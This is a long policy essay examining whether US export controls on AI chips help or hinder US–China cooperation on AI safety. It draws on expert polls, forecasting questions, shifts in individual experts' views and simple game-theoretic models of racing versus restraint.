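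Gregory Allen, who had interviewed Chinese officials in 2018, was by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. His paper *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published days after the rules, explained how each restriction blocked a way around another. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips might design and manufacture their own, so Washington also restricted design software and chipmaking machines. Because China might then build its own machines, Washington restricted their components too. Allen concluded that the United States was strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill".

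Sullivan's speech made it harder to reassure Beijing. An American diplomat can explain a ban on selling chips to weapons laboratories as a limited precaution. But if the aim is the largest possible lead, no level of Chinese technology would satisfy Washington, and Chinese officials can see that from the speech.

### From shipped chips to rented ones

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by selling China versions that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the data-exchange threshold with one for computing power relative to a chip's size, which covered those versions too. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the department extended the controls in December 2024 to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips.

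Biden's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would also have restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The Trump administration never enforced it. In January 2026 the administration eased controls on Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-tier chip, by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. By 11 May it had approved the sale of almost 880,000 H200s and comparable chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Nvidia says it shipped only limited volumes.

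Chinese developers that could not import the best chips could rent them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting overseas and another 7% from smuggled chips.

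The rule of 16 November 2026 targets this rented capacity. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

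Exporters must also keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on who owns their customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Those records could matter for later cooperation, because any agreement between the two governments to limit training would require knowing how many chips each company was using. Washington will now have some of that information about Chinese companies abroad.

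But the rule may also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips in domestic data centres, where Americans can see the least. Investors apparently expected this. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9% the next day, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that Beijing's priority was to end China's dependence on the United States within two to three years (*US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, NDTV Profit).

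### The distrust argument

People who think controls prevent cooperation argue that Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back, and so suspects that American safety proposals have the same purpose. They say this leads Beijing to refuse the proposals or send people who will not say much.

There is strong evidence for the first step in this sequence, that export controls anger Beijing. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that the controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. After the November rule, the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

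There is also some evidence that the suspicion extends from chips to AI safety. When Biden issued the AI Diffusion Rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun contrasted it with China's own proposals for governing AI. He said the United States was trying to preserve its dominance while China actively supported global governance (Pakistan Today, *China to take action to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions*, 2025). China's safety framework of September 2026 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk.

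American policy has given Beijing another reason to connect the two subjects. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos publicly. It gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences, but none was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request. In June, after Anthropic released a version with safeguards, the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to both models, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. Washington later lifted the order for the version with safeguards. There were good reasons to keep a hacking tool from a rival, but a Chinese official could fairly say that Americans were citing a model's dangers as a reason to deny it to China.

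There is no good evidence for the last step in the sequence, in which suspicion causes Beijing to withhold cooperation it would otherwise have offered. Governments often complain loudly about another country's policy while working with that country on something else. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the AI talks, though Beijing had long wanted them reopened. Five days later Beijing still agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

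### The leverage argument

Treasury Secretary Bessent argued the opposite at the Economic Club of New York in June 2026. He said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead", and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Bessent says only that the current US lead makes Beijing willing to talk, whereas McGuire wants a much larger lead so that Beijing will accept limits. Both could be right, because a country may join talks for many reasons that would not persuade it to stop training a model.

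The claim that an American lead could bring China to talks supports export controls only if the controls caused much of that lead. American companies also attract researchers from around the world and have more money to spend on computing power. If those advantages explain most of the lead, Washington could loosen some controls and keep its leverage.

Mythos is probably the best evidence for Bessent's view. MacCarthy and Schonander call its announcement the turning point in the movement to restart talks, and the leaders agreed to a dialogue about five weeks later. Chinese officials had just learned that an American company could find security holes in software they depended on. But fear of the technology itself would also explain their willingness to talk. If a British company had built Mythos, Beijing might have been just as keen to discuss what criminals could do with such a model. Gewirtz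 offers an even simpler explanation, that Beijing saw little downside in talking.

Supporters of the controls add that a lead lets Washington be cautious, because a country a year ahead can spend three months testing a dangerous model and remain in front. The arithmetic is correct, and Anthropic did hold Mythos back from the public. But it is less certain that anyone will use the lead this way. In the same speech, Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk of AI, above safety or job losses, and an official who believes that has little reason to give up any of the lead for testing. A national lead may also give individual companies no extra time, because an American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company.

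### What the timing shows

If export controls prevent cooperation, talks should falter after Washington tightens them and recover after it loosens them. If controls give Washington leverage, talks should follow new restrictions. There are examples of both.

| Change in the controls | AI diplomacy around that time | Seems to support |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first rules on chips for the whole country | No agreement on AI talks for 13 months | Distrust |
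| October 2023: tighter rules, in force from 17 November | Leaders agree to AI talks on 15 November | Leverage |
| December 2024: limits on memory chips | Nuclear statement two weeks earlier; no AI talks in 2025 | Distrust |
| January to May 2026: easier licensing of H200s | Leaders agree to AI talks in May | Distrust |
| November 2026: limits on rented chips | Leaders meet three days later and discuss AI | Leverage, weakly |

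In the second row, Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks two days before the new restrictions took effect (the effective date is from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, 2023). Beijing had known about the restrictions for a month. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that new controls make AI talks impossible, but it does not show that the controls helped. The two leaders were trying to repair relations after the balloon incident, and AI was one item among several.

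The lapse in 2025 is weak evidence for distrust, because by December 2024 the AI talks had already gone more than six months without a second session. Beijing retaliated for that month's US chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into chips and military equipment, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so stopping its sale hurts Washington far more than cancelling a meeting on AI safety would. Calm in the AI talks therefore does not mean Beijing has accepted a new control.

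Talks resumed in May 2026 after the US loosened chip export licensing, as the distrust argument predicts. They also followed Mythos, a trade truce and a change in Trump's approach to China. Any of these could have been enough to restart the talks.

The Shenzhen summit looks at first like strong evidence that export controls give Washington leverage. Washington imposed a sweeping restriction on AI chips. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the Chinese commerce ministry said the move broke the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Xi then gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. On 24 November Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January.

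Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing was relying on Trump personally to stop further controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If she is right, the new rule gave Xi a reason to be friendly. But he wanted relief from chip restrictions, and a promise to cooperate on AI may have been just an easy courtesy to Trump, who could grant that relief. Beijing extended the minerals truce hours after Trump helped restore Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, as head of Nvidia. It is also not known whether officials held the AI session planned for the summit.

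Five cases would be too few to settle the question even if they all pointed the same way. Diplomacy also affects the controls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent spent months pushing for the November rule while Trump's courtship of Xi slowed it down. Bessent prevailed hours before leaving for Asia, after Huang had resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. The rule's timing owed more to that scandal at Nvidia than to anyone's theory of how to negotiate about AI. Because diplomacy can delay controls, a period with many meetings and few new controls could mean that restraint made the meetings possible, or that the meetings led Washington to hold back.

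Better evidence would come from what happens inside meetings. If Chinese engineers described their testing methods freely until a new chip rule and then stopped, the distrust argument would be much stronger. Researchers could also compare how much Chinese institutions share with Americans and with safety institutes in countries that have not restricted chip sales. If they are equally guarded with both, American controls are probably not the main reason.

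### DeepSeek and the size of the lead

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model on many tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek said it had trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 Nvidia chips and that the final run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

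R1 is better evidence of a gap in the first export controls than of what Chinese developers can do without good chips. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, one of the versions Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and Washington did not restrict them until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Many people nevertheless concluded from R1 that the controls had failed. They reasoned that if a Chinese company could nearly match OpenAI with so few chips, the controls were creating distrust in China and achieving very little.

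Dario Amodei of Anthropic drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek in an essay that January. He thought its model roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost broadly in line with the usual fall in prices. He argued that better methods would make each chip more valuable, so the number of chips each country had would matter more. Allen later drew attention to enforcement, reporting for CSIS in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million AI chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC despite the controls.

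Estimates of the gap between the two countries' best models have since stayed in the same range. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. McGuire put the gap at eight months that May. Kimi K3 may then have narrowed it for a time. The gap in chips is wider. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind, The Straits Times reported, though he had an interest in saying so.

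Judging by these figures, the controls do not seem to have produced the lead that Sullivan wanted or that McGuire thinks would change Beijing's mind. But we can't tell from the figures how large the gap would be without controls. Chinese developers might have caught up by now if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted, and the effect of the November rule will take time to appear.

As the gap narrows, Washington has more to gain from talks because it would depend more on the safeguards that Chinese companies choose. When Chinese models were far behind, Americans could treat China's safety standards as China's problem. With a gap of seven or eight months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closely guarded American model could appear in a freely downloadable Chinese model within a year. Bessent's argument implies, however, that Beijing becomes less willing to talk as it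 catches up.

DeepSeek's success probably also gave Chinese leaders a reason to think they could catch up despite the controls, which makes a limit on development less attractive. But if Singer and Sheehan are right that Chinese leaders are more willing to regulate when they feel confident, that success could make Beijing more open to imposing its own safety rules.

### Keeping safety talks separate

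MacCarthy and Schonander propose excluding export controls from the safety talks. They would rule out trades such as giving China better chips in return for limits on its open models. American officials who want tougher controls could then support the talks without feeling that they were bargaining the controls away. McGuire agrees, and has written that even escalating the controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

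The agreement of September 2026 suggests that Beijing can accept this arrangement, at least at first. It may also help that the two countries discuss chips in a separate channel. When Washington warned companies in May 2025 about using Huawei's AI chips, Beijing protested through the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to IstoÉ's *China diz que posição dos EUA sobre Huawei vai contra conversas*.

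A separate outlet for complaints has not kept them out of AI talks in the past, however. The two governments already had economic working groups when they held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, but the Chinese delegation still used those talks to attack American restrictions. Daniel Remler of CNAS told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials would certainly bring up the controls again, whatever Washington says is negotiable, because the controls are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI.

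American officials themselves have trouble keeping chip disputes separate from talks on AI risk. Bessent was due to discuss testing standards and an emergency channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen, and an official told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent also planned to raise the Nvidia spying affair there. Bessent had pushed through the chip rule days earlier, apparently in part to gain leverage in the AI talks, so he can hardly expect the vice premier to treat the two subjects as unrelated.

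The trade truce further weakens the separation. Bloomberg reported that the truce rested partly on a tacit bargain in which Washington held off new technology restrictions while Beijing kept critical minerals flowing. If so, the controls were negotiable in practice, though not in the talks on AI safety. Beijing has good reason to try to widen that bargain, but Congress is not party to it. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January, and lawmakers are unlikely to let a meeting on red-teaming affect their votes.

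How well the separation holds will probably depend on what the two sides discuss. Engineers can compare ways of testing a model for reliability without mentioning chips. Cybersecurity is harder, because a Chinese official may ask why China should discuss the dangers of models like Mythos while Washington won't let it use them for defence. Talks on limiting training would have to cover chips, because inspectors would need to count them. Beijing would also ask why it should accept a limit when Washington was already restricting which chips it could buy.

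## Who changed their mind, and what polls of experts show

So many people have written about AI cooperation with China that a reader can find a quotation to support almost any claim about what "the experts" think. Polls avoid this problem by asking everyone the same questions. Very few polls cover this subject, and the most relevant had only 13 respondents.

### Thirteen experts and twelve topics

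Kimmel published that poll in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Seven of his respondents were former US officials who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six were involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety work. The respondents rated twelve possible topics for official talks, scoring each from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Kimmel took the topics partly from Siddiqui and colleagues' recommendations and partly from news coverage of the planned dialogue.

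Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, but the former officials doubted that much of it would happen. They put only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

Biden and Xi had already agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons, which probably made further progress on that issue easier to imagine. Open-source software is an attractive area for cooperation because companies in both countries often rely on the same code, so one repair protects everyone. Until the repair is ready, though, either country could use a list of flaws to attack the other. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help, but that the work itself would require close cooperation.

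Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that today's models, or those available soon, could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed discussions on nuclear risk

Of the four leading topics, the former officials rated only nuclear risk above 50% for feasibility. The other three led because respondents thought them important, because the Track 2 group was more hopeful about them, or both. A combined score doesn't show which of these reasons applies. A topic rated 2 for feasibility and 5 for value ties with one rated 5 and 2, whether the pollster adds or multiplies the ratings, although a negotiator would treat the two topics very differently.

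Kimmel concludes that talks should focus on chemical, biological and similar threats, because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. This argument is reasonable, but the ratings he reports from former officials better support starting with nuclear risk.

The poll is also very small. If Kimmel averaged the ratings, one former official switching from 1 to 5 would raise that group's score by almost 0.6 points, which could easily move a topic across the middle of the scale. The former officials all came from Kimmel's professional contacts, and the Track 2 group came from his contacts and their referrals. He does not say whether any of the six was Chinese, so the poll may include nobody from China, the country whose willingness to cooperate Americans most often doubt.

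Several things could explain the gap between the groups. The former officials have watched talks with Beijing fail and may have learned from it. Track 2 participants may know more about what Chinese experts would be willing to discuss, but people who think such meetings are pointless tend to stop going, so those who remain are likely to be hopeful. The two groups may also have understood "meaningful progress" differently, since a negotiator may want a signed text and a scientist may be satisfied with a frank exchange about testing.

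Kimmel had not asked these people the same questions before, so his poll shows a disagreement in September 2026 but not whether either group had become more or less hopeful.

### Former officials outside the poll

Other former officials, who spoke to Chow that July, sounded more positive and thought the talks served American security. Neither they nor Kimmel's respondents are a representative sample, and the two groups were answering different questions. Someone can think talks are useful for learning about China's weaknesses and still think agreement on most topics is unlikely. Singer, who supports talks, called former officials' scepticism appropriate because the 2024 Geneva meeting had not produced meaningful progress.

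Kimmel's two categories also overlap in practice. Sarah Beran was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council when Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, and by September 2026 she was about to lead the National Committee on US–China Relations, which runs several Track 2 dialogues. According to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she considers AI the most important topic for the two countries to discuss but also one of the most difficult, because each fears the other will use AI to hold it back.

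Beran said that while she was in government, her side used unofficial Track 2 dialogues to float ideas about restarting the military talks, including who should attend and what they should discuss. Officials then took those ideas into formal negotiations, and Biden and Xi restored the talks at Woodside.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in Track 2 talks on military AI, made a larger claim, telling KPBS that the leaders' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons "was only possible" because of years of such dialogue. He may be right, but he is judging the importance of meetings he attended, and the two governments had their own reasons to agree to a statement that required so little of them. Beran's account is stronger evidence of influence because she worked in both channels and can say what passed between them.

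Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins and the think tank New America, attended several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing that summer and found them "very substantive". They reinforced her view that the two countries have a lot of common ground. She also said that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. That is an advantage of Track 2, but it also means a good unofficial meeting can make official agreement look easier than it is.

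### Why a popular answer need not be a likely one

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the think tank where McGuire works, ran a much larger survey from 30 April to 16 June 2026. It drew 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that respondents most often named an agreement between the United States and China as the likely driver of binding rules on AI.

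This result assumes that a binding framework emerges, so it doesn't show that respondents were more hopeful than Kimmel's former officials. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* asked who was most likely to have driven the framework "If a binding multilateral AI governance framework emerges by 2035". Someone who gave such a framework a 2% chance could still choose a US–China agreement if the other routes seemed even less likely. CFR asked separately how likely a binding treaty with verification was.

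In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 80% of respondents thought international rules in 2035 would be closer to fragmented than to coherent. Brandt and Segal themselves call a US–China agreement "a dim prospect".

They also write there that more than 70% of respondents regard a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change, but CFR did not ask which trigger was most likely. Respondents rated separately how far each of seven events would shift their expectations, and more than 70% thought that an accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. The result still fits McGuire's belief that only a large American lead or a frightening disaster would change minds in Beijing.

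CFR recruited respondents from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes, so many of them may not have been China specialists. Of those who gave their location, 84% were in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. The results combine answers given before and after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart AI talks.

### Forecasts of a dialogue and of a treaty

In January 2022, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next six months, will U.S. and China announce the establishment* (2022) asked forecasters how likely the two countries were to announce "an ongoing bilateral dialog mechanism that includes discussions of emerging technologies" in that period. The instructions required technologies such as AI to be a core part of it. When the question closed on 29 June, the 80 forecasters gave such an announcement a 1% chance.

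No such announcement came within six months, so the forecasters were right. But about 17 months later, Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to hold AI talks. A correct forecast about a six-month deadline doesn't show that forecasters know much about whether rivals can eventually cooperate. Even the Woodside agreement might not have met the question's wording, since it led to only one meeting. The regular dialogue agreed in September 2026 fits the wording better.

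In September 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and the forecasting site Metaculus published the first results of a project on AI and nuclear weapons. They wanted to estimate whether confidence-building measures between the United States and China would succeed, but *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) began with the dangers and gave no odds for any agreement.

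Their forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would learn of it by 2038. The figure for China was 15%. One forecaster thought China somewhat more likely than the United States to do it (70% against 60%) but much less likely to be found out (15% against 35%). It is similarly difficult to forecast whether the two countries will keep a promise about nuclear command, because a broken promise may never become public.

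Metaculus has asked about a treaty more directly in *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which opened on 12 March 2024 and covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A very similar Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, is about whether the two countries will have signed one. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* lists a later forecast for both questions.

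| Wording | Date of reading | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Party to" a treaty | December 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| "Party to" a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| "Party to" a treaty | Later in 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |
| Treaty "signed" | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Treaty "signed" | Later in 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

Around the turn of 2025, forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States and China would be party to a treaty by 2030, but a 35% chance that they would have signed one. Part of the gap makes sense, because a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. Part of the gap may also reflect who answered, since only 19 people had forecast on the question about signing.

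Both forecasts fell during 2025, when the official talks had lapsed. But the number of people forecasting the chance of a signature rose from 19 to 26 between the two readings, so that forecast could have fallen because the seven newcomers were more pessimistic, even if none of the original 19 changed their minds.

These forecasts concern a treaty, the most demanding kind of cooperation, though it need not be bilateral. A weak United Nations treaty that both countries joined might count if it monitored AI development in some way. All the forecasts were recorded before talks resumed in May 2026. The volunteer forecasters seem to have thought a treaty unlikely but far from impossible. Their forecasts are of almost no use for estimating the odds of a working hotline.

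The 2019 survey report *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* is the closest thing to an early baseline, but it covered the general public and different topics, so comparing it with Kimmel's results would show little about how opinion changed.

### The same people, early and late

Because no polls were repeated, the best evidence that experts changed their minds is what the same people wrote at different times. Sheehan is the clearest case because he said he had changed his mind and explained why. By 2024, evidence from Chinese research and policy had persuaded him that many scientists and officials in China shared Western fears of extreme AI risks.

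This made him more hopeful about one condition for cooperation, but not about cooperation of every kind. His proposals in 2026 were still modest.

It is less clear whether Ding changed his mind, because he has not put odds on cooperation in either his early or later work. As a doctoral student, he rejected the comparison with the Cold War arms race in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*. One of his reasons was that missiles could be counted and military AI could not. This difference supports his argument against talk of a race, but it also makes a treaty on military AI harder to check.

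Schmidt Sciences interviewed him after his book on technology and great powers came out in August 2024. By then he was studying cooperation through industry associations, which does not require counting weapons. This follows from his early view that companies, laboratories and local governments in China have their own aims. If Beijing does not control everything, some useful cooperation can take place below the level of national governments.

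Ding said he was surprised by China's good safety record in aviation and nuclear power. He also saw "growing momentum" behind AI safety in China, where groups were developing tests of, for example, whether a model could lie to its users. In 2018 he had called the discussion of safety only "emerging". So he became more positive about China's ability to manage risk and its interest in doing so. His evidence doesn't show that the two governments are more likely to reach an agreement.

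Kania moved towards engagement early. In April 2018 she doubted that norms for AI would work, because norms for cyberspace had failed. By the end of 2019 she and Imbrie had written the fullest plan for cooperation of that period. The two positions are compatible, because the plan began with definitions and low-sensitivity research. She and Imbrie gave reasons for trying small steps but did not present the plan as a change of mind. Both texts predate the 2022 chip rules, so they can't show how the rules affected her view.

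In 2019 Allen reported the concerns Chinese officials had shared with him and said Washington should judge Beijing by its actions. His later papers examined how the chip controls worked and where they had gaps. These papers don't show that he had given up on cooperation, since a person can analyse export controls without holding any particular view of safety talks. His priorities also changed less than the shift in subject suggests, because he had already put American competitiveness first in 2019.

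In 2018, Helen Toner co-wrote a warning against zero-sum thinking about AI. Her most quoted recent remark comes from 80,000 Hours' *Helen Toner on the geopolitics of AI in China*, from November 2025, in which she said the US and Chinese governments "are barely talking at all". This was true at the time, as they had held no official AI dialogue since Geneva. But she could have said it whether she thought talks were hopeless or wanted them to start at once, so it gives no reason to think she had changed her mind about whether they could succeed.

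Kissinger shifted more visibly, though he changed his recommendation more than his view of how well controls would work. In 2019 he doubted that arms control for AI was possible, but in 2023 he and Allison called for talks that might lead to it. Their new argument was that only two countries could then build the most advanced models. They still thought AI much harder to count than missiles, so his earlier problem of secrecy remained.

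McGuire has been consistent over a shorter period. He said in May that he had low expectations because China still believes it can catch up, and he gave the same reason after the Washington summit, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### Different people in the debate

Of these seven people, only Sheehan clearly explained a change of mind about something relevant to whether the governments can cooperate. Ding reported new evidence that surprised him. The others changed what they proposed or discussed more than they changed any stated estimate of success. Yet the public discussion sounded very different in 2026 than in 2018, partly because different people were taking part.

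If a newspaper had interviewed Kimmel's six Track 2 participants in 2024 and his seven former officials in 2026, it could have reported that experts were losing hope, even if none of the 13 had changed their mind.

The mix of experts who speak publicly has probably changed. Many of the best-known early texts came from researchers such as Ding and Kania, who read Chinese documents. After the 2022 chip rules and the Geneva talks, people who had worked on China policy inside government began to speak as private experts. McGuire, Gewirtz and Beran all served on Biden's National Security Council and could not have published their candid views of Beijing while in office. Readers may take McGuire's articles as a sign that expert opinion has hardened, although he may have held the same views for years.

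Among the newcomers to the debate, Beran wants the two countries to talk about AI, and the safety researchers who gained a larger audience after ChatGPT often favour cooperation. Politicians also joined in. When Treasury Secretary Bessent outlined the planned talks in May 2026, Semafor found that opinions on them did not divide neatly by party. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department officer, was open to the talks but wanted to see the details.

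In 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* collected public statements by technical and policy leaders and found that experts in both countries worried about losing control of AI. This is good evidence that the concern existed in both countries. But collections of quotations are especially sensitive to changes in who speaks publicly, and worried people have more reason to speak up than others do. A longer collection a few years later could mean that more experts had become worried, or only that the worried ones had become easier to find.

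Kimmel could begin to separate the two explanations by asking the same 13 people the same questions again, now that they have seen what the Washington summit produced.

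## How these judgments entered the arguments for racing and for restraint

Many officials rely on the kind of forecast found in a poll of 13 experts, though few will read such a poll. On 8 September 2026, shortly before he was due to lead an American delegation in talks with China on AI, Treasury Secretary Bessent dismissed a pause. "We can't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

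Bessent used his prediction that China would not pause to argue for a US policy. He may well be right about China, but his conclusion also depends on assumptions about how dangerous a race would be and how much the United States would lose by slowing down alone.

### How a forecast becomes a premise

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose the United States must choose between racing and restraint, where restraint means slowing its most advanced AI development. If both countries hold back, the result is worth 8 to the United States. If both race, it is worth 3. If the United States holds back while China races, it is worth 0. China always races if the United States does. If the United States holds back, China does the same with probability *p*.

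Racing is then worth 3. Restraint is worth 8 if China matches it and nothing if China doesn't, which averages out at 8*p*. Restraint is the better choice when 8*p* is more than 3, so when *p* is above 37.5%. The threshold moves a long way when the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | Restraint is better when | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8*p* > 3 | 37.5% |
| A race is more dangerous, so mutual racing is worth only 1 | 8*p* > 1 | 12.5% |
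| Holding back alone is a disaster, worth −4 | 8*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 3 | about 58% |
| Holding back alone is tolerable, worth 2 | 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 3 | about 17% |
| Racing gives the United States a good chance of pulling clear, so it is worth 5 | 8*p* > 5 | 62.5% |

Someone who puts *p* at 30% should favour racing in the first row and restraint in the second. A China specialist can help to estimate *p*, but judging the danger of a race mainly requires knowledge of AI, and judging the harm from falling behind partly requires knowledge of military power. Two people can therefore accept the same specialist's judgment of Beijing and argue for opposite policies.

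Other estimates are also easy to mistake for *p*, the chance that Beijing would match restraint if the United States held back. The Metaculus forecasts of a treaty include the possibility that Washington never offers one. Kimmel's respondents estimated whether talks would make meaningful progress on a topic, not whether Beijing would match restraint. Beijing could also sign an agreement without matching restraint. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent enforcement against it. If they are right, the chance that Beijing would sign a limit on AI could be well above *p*.

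Researchers build formal models of AI races to explain the rival's choice instead of treating it as a fixed probability. In "Racing to the Precipice", an early example, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that could skimp on safety to get ahead. In their model, the danger grew when the teams saw each other as enemies and as they learned more about each other's progress. The second result counts against the expectation that openness calms a race.

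*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a more recent two-player model built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The researchers varied the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. Depending on these factors, both players pause, both race, or both would like to pause but fear that the other will take advantage. In the fourth case, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the player behind speeds up to overtake it.

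That last case worries Bessent. In the model, the player that is behind stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its supply of chips is cut. This would be a reason to put more effort into convincing Chinese officials of the danger than into another chip rule. McGuire would disagree, since he thinks a widening gap is what would frighten them. The model can't settle that, because its result depends on an assumption about how a country that is behind would reason.

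### Arguments for racing or for securing a lead first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), quote his claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty during a close race was almost fanciful. He expected that once both governments understood the stakes, each would fear that the other was about to break out of the treaty and would try to do so first. He hoped the United States would get far enough ahead to offer China a deal from a position of strength.

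This reasoning would apply to any two rivals, so it doesn't depend on evidence about Chinese politics. By mid-2024 he could have weighed some such evidence, including the Beijing statement on red lines that March. It might not have changed his mind, because he expected governments that took the danger seriously to take the potential military advantage just as seriously. In the example's terms, he put *p* near zero while the race was close and thought it could rise only after the United States had nearly won.

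McGuire later recommended the same order, a larger lead and then a bargain, with more evidence about China behind it.

In November 2024 the congressional US–China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as people do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats this as a sign that the race narrative had taken hold in the United States.

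The commission regularly hears from China specialists, including Ding. His more reassuring testimony was five years old when the commission made its recommendation, so it did not misrepresent him by taking a more alarmed view. But it recommended a race to AGI in particular, and to justify that, it needed evidence not just that China is good at AI, but that China is also racing for AGI or is likely to start if the United States doesn't.

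The historical comparison with the original Manhattan Project is awkward. That project began partly because scientists feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building one, but the Americans continued the project.

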